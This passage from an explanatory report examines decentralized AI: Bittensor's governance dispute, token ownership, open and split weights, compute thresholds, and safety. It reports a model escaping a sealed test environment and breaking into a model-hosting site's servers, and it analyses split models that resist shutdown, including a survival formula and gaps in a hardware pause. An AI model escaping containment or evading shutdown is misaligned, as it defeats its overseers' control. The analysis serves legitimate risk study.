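Dare's exit also cost other people money. Within hours of the announcement, he sold subnet tokens for about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million, according to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* (2026). Many in the community called it a rug pull, crypto slang for insiders selling their holdings and abandoning everyone else. Several subnet owners took Steeves's side. According to TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*, Will Squires, whose company Macrocosmos runs three subnets, said that Steeves had funded Covenant's training subnet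 and written its first incentive system. These owners earn their living from the network, so they had reason to defend it. If Squires is right, Bittensor's most celebrated project also owed a lot to Steeves.

The documents support much of Dare's case about the triumvirate. Bittensor's *Governance* says that three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, the organization behind the network, control all privileged operations, including changes to the software. An April 2026 copy of Bittensor's roadmap adds that any two of the three keys are enough, and calls this a "centralized model" that must end. The documents don't show whether Steeves tells the keyholders what to do.

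Steeves soon took over the subnets Covenant had left behind. According to TAO Daily's *Is Subnet 3 a Buy Right Now?*, he said his team had enough stake to move the subnets' ownership keys to developers who had worked on them. Within four days of the exit, he had rebuilt the training subnet and renamed it Teutonic. The network seems to have survived losing its best-known team, but its co-founder led the recovery.

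### What has changed since

Before the dispute, a subnet's owner kept the position for as long as the subnet existed. Bittensor's *Conviction* points out that an owner could stop working and still collect 18%, and stakers could do nothing about it. An upgrade in July 2026 let others contest ownership. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) describes a score called conviction, which people build by locking alpha in a subnet. Bittensor made takeovers harder in August, after another upgrade had accidentally made them cheaper.

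Under the current rule, in Bittensor's *Conviction locks*, a challenger can take over a subnet that is more than a year old by collecting more conviction than anyone else and more than 18% of its eligible alpha. With a permanent lock of m tokens, conviction after t days is

c = m × (1 − e^(−t/43))

If a subnet has 6 million eligible tokens, a challenger needs more than 1.08 million of conviction. Locking 1.2 million tokens reaches that in about 100 days. The owner's locks count in full immediately, so an owner who sees the challenge coming can wait until the end and then lock enough tokens to beat it. Manifold Labs' *Conviction Will Be Quiet*, by a Bittensor developer, made a similar argument about the July version and predicted that most challenges wouldn't be worth trying. The owner of a neglected subnet is now easier to remove, but the power to do it belongs to people with a lot of tokens.

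Control of the network itself has hardly changed. In late 2024, Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) described a Senate that had to approve proposals from the triumvirate, the network's three keyholders. The Senate was made up of the largest delegates, validators who stake on other people's behalf. The software no longer includes the Senate's vote, and there is now no on-chain voting. In August 2026, RaoFoundation's *Runtime 448 (proposed)*, an upgrade, was still waiting for the triumvirate's signatures. On paper, the triumvirate faces fewer checks than it did two years ago.

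Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) describes a replacement. A selected group of up to 20 people would submit proposals, and two of the three triumvirate members would have to approve each one. Approved proposals would then go to up to 32 reviewers, drawn from the biggest stakers and the owners of the most valuable subnets. A proposal would take effect unless 51% of the reviewers voted against it within a day or two. The plan was not in operation as of early August 2026, and none of the releases Bittensor lists through October introduces it.

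### What a token holder owns

Someone who buys TAO might expect a vote, an income, an asset to sell, or part of an AI model. Holders currently have no vote on upgrades, but they can choose which validator to stake with, which adds weight to that validator's scores. Alpha holders can also back a challenger for a subnet.

Staking income is easy to misread because it comes from new tokens, which dilute everyone, and customers need not have paid for anything. Nearly half of all TAO is staked on root, where holders don't pick a particular subnet. In July 2026, Bittensor's *v441 upgrade* put their return at 6.6% a year in TAO, which took 26% of all new emissions. But the network was creating TAO fast enough to add about 11.7% a year to the 11.2 million already issued, before subtracting the tokens it recycles. At those rates, a root staker who reinvested everything would end the year with 6.6%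 more TAO but a share of the total about 4.5% smaller.

That leaves the resale value, which depends on what the next buyer will pay. The events of April showed how quickly that can change.

Covenant AI released Covenant-72B's weights under an Apache license, which lets anybody use, alter or sell them without paying. A person who has never owned any TAO has the same rights to the model as the largest holder. When Covenant AI left, it could take its research with it, and token holders had no legal claim to stop it. The open license is good for the public and meets one of the aims of decentralized AI, but it means the "ownership" in the sales pitch can't refer to the network's best-known product.

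Bittensor is not unusual in this. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) compares ten leading projects and lists what each token is for, mostly payment, staking and voting. It lists royalties, which are closer to an owner's income, for two projects, Cortex and Story, and a share in a model's weights for none. All but Cortex do at least part of their computing off the blockchain. Mafrur, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, concludes that many of these projects copy the structure of a centralized AI service and add a token for payment and governance.

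The review is not always skeptical enough of how projects describe their own governance. It describes Bittensor's decisions as "made collectively by token holders", but even under the rules at the time, foundation employees wrote the proposals and only the largest delegates voted on them.

A token can give its holder a real claim on a model only if people can't download the model. With open weights, any competitor could offer the same model and pay the contributors nothing. Splitting the weights, as Pluralis does in Agora, means that anyone who wants an answer has to go through the network. The network could then charge for answers and pass the fees to the people who trained the model, perhaps in proportion to the tokens they earned by training it.

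The design only works if nobody can collect all the pieces. Each newcomer needs a copy of the layers it will work on, so someone who joined repeatedly under different names might eventually gather the whole set unless the admission system prevented it. Pluralis controls admissions and the saved copies, so contributors have to trust the company for now, much as Bittensor's holders have to trust three keyholders. A rival could also train a cheaper imitation on the model's answers without seeing the weights. Splitting the weights doesn't give contributors a right to the fees, either. They would still need a contract, or software that nobody can change without their consent, to set their share of each payment.

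## Judging whether decentralization makes AI safer

Splitting up a model's weights matters for safety as well as ownership, because people who never hold the whole model can't strip out its safeguards, and the holders of the pieces could stop it by refusing to cooperate. Buterin raised this possibility in *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications* in January 2024. He thought a single decentralized AI that everyone would trust was the hardest combination of crypto and AI to get right. But he wrote that if a network trained and ran one under encryption, so that nobody saw the weights, the AI would have a natural kill switch and could refuse malicious requests.

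### Buterin's reservations

A year later, in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) more bluntly criticized many promoters of decentralized AI for paying too little attention to defense. He argued that their approach might stop one faction from ruling everyone, but where attacking is easier than defending, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as a protector and staying in charge permanently. He also thought the approach offered no good way to prevent humans as a whole from losing power to AIs. This second objection is harder for the industry to answer. Ownership would be almost fully decentralized if millions of people each owned an AI that out-earned and out-argued them, but those people might still have little say in what happens.

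In February 2026 he objected to the idea of "working on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly whatever people can). In a post quoted by the crypto exchange MEXC, he called it "fundamentally undifferentiated" because it can mean doing something that someone else would do two months later anyway. He suggested modest alternatives: tools for running models on one's own device, private ways to pay for AI services, and methods of verifying what those services do, none of which requires training a model through a crypto network.

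Buterin has also become more willing to slow AI development. In March, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centers, Buterin preferred having the ability to cut computing power by 90–99% (Basu, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*). Later that month he debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the computing company Extropic and the e/acc advocate known online as Beff Jezos, in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). Verdon argued for the fastest possible progress, while Buterin wanted more careful progress to avoid concentrating power or losing control. In remarks Coinlive reported around that time, apparently from the debate, Buterin said that reaching AGI in eight years would be safer than in four. He thought a four-year delay was worthwhile but a 400-year delay was unacceptable, and he doubted that humanity could choose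 the slower path at all. By November he was backing a slowdown in the data-center race, according to Francis (2026) in *Crypto Bubble Check*.

His latest essay is about who should be in front. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, attacks what the writer Scott Alexander calls plan C: safety-minded companies race ahead, pause just before AI becomes dangerous, and spend their lead making it safe. Buterin objects that everyone who wants to win a race thinks they are the good guys. If several labs adopt the plan, each has reason to see the others' progress as a threat. (He is a little hard on Alexander, who still supports campaigning for a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, points out.)

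The essay is sympathetic to labs that publish their weights, in China and elsewhere. It also proposes a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights between jurisdictions, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. Open weights and the sandbox are hard to combine in one model, because splitting the weights can't protect them once they are public. They make more sense for different models, with open weights for those whose risks are tolerable and the sandbox for the most dangerous.

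### Models that nobody can recall

Projects can combine the features of decentralized AI in different ways, and each feature brings its own danger and its own possible protection.

| Feature | Possible danger | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Nobody can recall a dangerous model | Nobody can cut off its users |
| Open participation | Nobody vets the contributors | No single supplier can stop the work |
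| Split weights | The model may be hard to switch off | Users can't remove its safeguards |
| Dispersed control | Nobody can order a halt or answer for harm | No small group can take over |

The most familiar safety argument is about open weights:

1. Once a developer publishes weights, anyone can copy them, and nobody can recall the copies.
2. Anyone with a copy can remove the model's safeguards.
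3. Some models will be able to help a small group do enormous harm.
4. Publishing the weights of such a model therefore gives that help to everyone, permanently.

The first two premises are solid. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, and Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often remove the safeguards easily. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which concerns what a model can do, regardless of how its developers trained it. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Most of the capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Covenant-72B, which performs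 roughly like a model from 2023, gave attackers no capabilities they couldn't already get by downloading other models.

Decentralized training would add to this danger if a network overtook the companies that publish weights or, as seems more likely, if those companies stopped publishing. A government can pressure a company to keep a model private, but a network of strangers has no head office to pressure. Khawam thinks export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. For such a network, the most likely chokepoint is the supply of chips.

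One reply is that capabilities will inevitably spread and society should prepare for it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the cost of matching any given capability falls too fast for containment to last. She calls the time between when a capability first appears and when it spreads widely an "adaptation buffer", and says governments should use it to strengthen defenses. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, likewise call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

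The institute estimates that the buffer for cyberattacks is four to seven months. That is long enough to patch a lot of software, but not to replace a hospital's old computers, and it would be very short for preparing against a new biological threat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, a newsletter that follows AI safety, warns that some new capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models had no large lead. The case for resilience doesn't justify publishing everything, because each early release reduces the time defenders may need to prepare.

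Ownership is a better argument for open weights. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, calls them the only way a user can truly own an AI, but concedes that they make it impossible to keep criminals from using the technology.

### Who answers for an open run?

Safety laws mostly put duties on a model's developer. One argument is that if hundreds of strangers train a model together and none of them controls the result, nobody has those duties and a victim has nobody to sue.

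The argument doesn't fit Covenant-72B, because Covenant AI managed the training run and a court would obviously start there. Responsibility is harder to assign the more decentralized a project really is. Regulators are likely to ask who is responsible, and a project that has told investors nobody is in charge can't easily name someone.

Buterin considered who could be held liable for harm caused by AI. He thought users were the best target in principle, since they decide what an AI does, but many are too poor to pay for a disaster or too anonymous to be held responsible. Developers and deployers, such as a company selling inference, could also be liable. His most unusual suggestion was to hold people liable for equipment of theirs that an AI hijacks, which would push everyone to secure their computers. Holding deployers and equipment owners liable could work even for a model with no identifiable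 developer.

He also proposed something like a tax on control, under which people who build something they control would owe the public a share of that control. The builders of a network that nobody controls would owe nothing. That may be reasonable for ordinary software, but it looks like a loophole for a dangerous model.

### How far below the legal thresholds?

Spreading a training run over many smaller sites, instead of using one giant data center, doesn't keep it below the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53, because both laws count total operations. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. However, a run spread over many sites might be harder to notice.

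The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the race to superintelligence, proposed much stricter rules in November 2025. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, so it would fall in the monitored range. The draft also treats chips networked to work together as a single cluster, even if they are far apart.

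Renting Covenant-72B's machines would cost roughly $2.4 million, and the cost column below scales up that figure. The column leaves out the compute that larger networks waste, so the real costs would be higher.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Multiple of Covenant-72B | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's proposed ban | 10²⁴ | 2 | $5 million |
| EU systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 21 | $50 million |
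| California frontier model | 10²⁶ | 208 | $500 million |

At $285, TAO's price just after Covenant AI's exit, Bittensor creates about $1 million of new TAO a day. A training run at the EU threshold would cost about seven weeks of all that new TAO, and one at California's about 16 months. Bittensor could conceivably fund the first if it made it a high enough priority, but the second looks far off. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 20 times a year, internet training would pass the EU threshold about a year after Covenant-72B, but no larger run has appeared in the nine months since that model's release.

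A permissionless training run is also hard to hide. Its organizers have to advertise for strangers, tell them how to join and pay them on a public ledger, and Covenant AI wanted as much publicity as possible. A closed group using the same bandwidth-saving methods would be harder to spot, so the training methods matter more for oversight than the blockchain does.

A low operation count doesn't prove that a model is safe either. Writing about an earlier California bill, Buterin warned that rules based on training cost go out of date quickly. He pointed out that DeepSeek had trained a leading model for only $6 million, and that developers were shifting their spending from training to inference.

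### Models that nobody can switch off

Some of the most useful thinking about the risks of split models comes from Alexander Long of Pluralis, the company that developed Agora. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes a model whose pieces sit on many machines, with several copies of each piece, and whose owners earn money from every answer. A few people can shut down a model in a data center by cutting the power, but this one keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to cover every piece. If the model is profitable, its owners have a reason to stay and newcomers have a reason to join. A persuasive model might also recruit more machines for itself. Long considers this "no-off problem" the most significant long-term risk of the approach.

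Long writes that stopping such a model would require all participants to withdraw within a short time. That is too pessimistic, since the model fails as soon as the last copy of any one piece goes offline. Suppose it has k pieces with r copies each, on separate machines, and each machine shuts down with probability p. The chance that the model survives is

(1 − pʳ)ᵏ

With 20 pieces and 10 copies of each, the model has a 98% chance of surviving if half the machines shut down, but only about a 0.02% chance if 90% do. An emergency shutdown would have to be very broad and very fast, because the remaining machines could replace the lost copies.

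Buterin saw a design much like this one as a kill switch. Both views could be right, depending on who holds the pieces. The design would make a decent kill switch if the holders were a dozen known institutions that agreed in advance when to stop, but not if they were thousands of anonymous owners who would lose income by stopping. Buterin's transparent sandbox could work if it resembles the first arrangement, although governments that distrust each other may disagree about when to stop.

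Long describes one way to stop a dangerous training run on a network with no off switch. If the network only spot-checks its participants and destroys the deposits of those it catches cheating, outsiders could join the run, submit bad updates and accept the losses. This method would fail if checking became near-perfect and took little compute, so the network would become harder to stop as it got better at catching fakes. It also would not stop a finished model that is already answering questions.

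Long still concludes that decentralized training would reduce overall risk. His best argument is that splitting the weights prevents malicious fine-tuning, because any change has to follow the network's rules. By his standard, this protection holds if nobody can assemble the model for less than the cost of training a new one. Agora doesn't meet that standard yet, because Pluralis runs the service that saves copies of the model.

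His other arguments are weaker. He says that public data and methods would remove the risk of hidden bad behavior, but they wouldn't stop a contributor from planting it, a gap that Gauntlet also has. He also expects cooperation on the largest models to ease the race between companies. That assumes one dominant network, and crypto has always had plenty of rival ones. Like Steeves, he cites Bitcoin as proof of how much computing hardware payments can bring together. Bitcoin's miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, some 70 times what the 350,000 chips Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would draw. But mining machines can't train a model, and mining requires much less communication between machines than training does.

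### Would a soft pause reach the network?

Buterin's soft pause would act on the hardware. Buterin wants the capacity to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. One way of doing it would work as follows:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip in new industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices.
2. Each week, three major international bodies sign a permission to keep running. At least one of them has no military ties.
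3. The hardware stops unless it receives all three signatures.
4. The same signatures work for every device, so nobody can approve one machine without approving all of them.

The last rule makes it hard for a government to exempt its own army, but it also means the pause can't target only one dangerous network. To stop a rogue model on Bittensor, the three bodies would have to stop nearly every AI data center on Earth, including those helping to defend against it.

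The pause would affect some decentralized networks. Covenant-72B's peers used data-center chips, so a similar run on newly made hardware would stop within a week, wherever the machines were. But only new chips would have the locks. Chips already sold would keep working, so the pause would become more effective only as they wore out. It would have very little effect on Agora, which ran mostly on consumer graphics cards.

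Buterin deliberately exempts consumer hardware to avoid putting kill switches in people's laptops, and he accepts that 1–10% of computing would keep running. That remainder can't normally compete with the big labs, but during a pause it might be the largest pool still running. Folding@home showed how much computing volunteers can pool, and a token network could pay people to do something similar. The pause would still slow frontier development a great deal, as intended, but it would also make networks like Agora more attractive to anyone determined to continue.

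Buterin himself calls the idea a temporary stopgap. Whatever takes a supercomputer today, he writes, a laptop will probably manage in five years.

### The danger of a few hands

The arguments so far treat the spread of AI as the danger, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, warns about concentrated control of AI. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems could take over their work. A leader might then seize power using AIs loyal only to them, AIs with secret loyalties, or AI capabilities that nobody else has.

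Buterin has the same worry about plan C, and how seriously people take it may depend on how much they trust authority. The 80,000 Hours podcast introduced an interview with him by calling trust in authority "the big under-the-radar driver" of disagreements about AI. Readers who distrust authority can cite the American order that shut down Anthropic's newest models in June, whatever the government's reasons for it.

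Centralized labs also make mistakes. *America Should Out-Open China*, by the crypto lobbying group Coin Center, cites an incident in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Coin Center counts this in favor of openness. The incident is good evidence that a leading lab can lose control of a model, but it doesn't show that the same model would do less damage if anyone could download it.

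The argument about concentrated power supports dispersed control, the last feature in the table above. It doesn't necessarily support open weights, since several companies, courts and governments could share access to a model and monitor each other without publishing its weights. Forethought mostly recommends measures of this kind, such as audits, rules against secret loyalties and access for more than one institution.

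It also doesn't support a token network whose control is for sale. If a vote weighted by stake replaced Bittensor's three keyholders, a rich buyer could acquire enough stake to put another small group in control. Somebody judging a project on this point should ask how much a majority would cost and who could stop the buyer.
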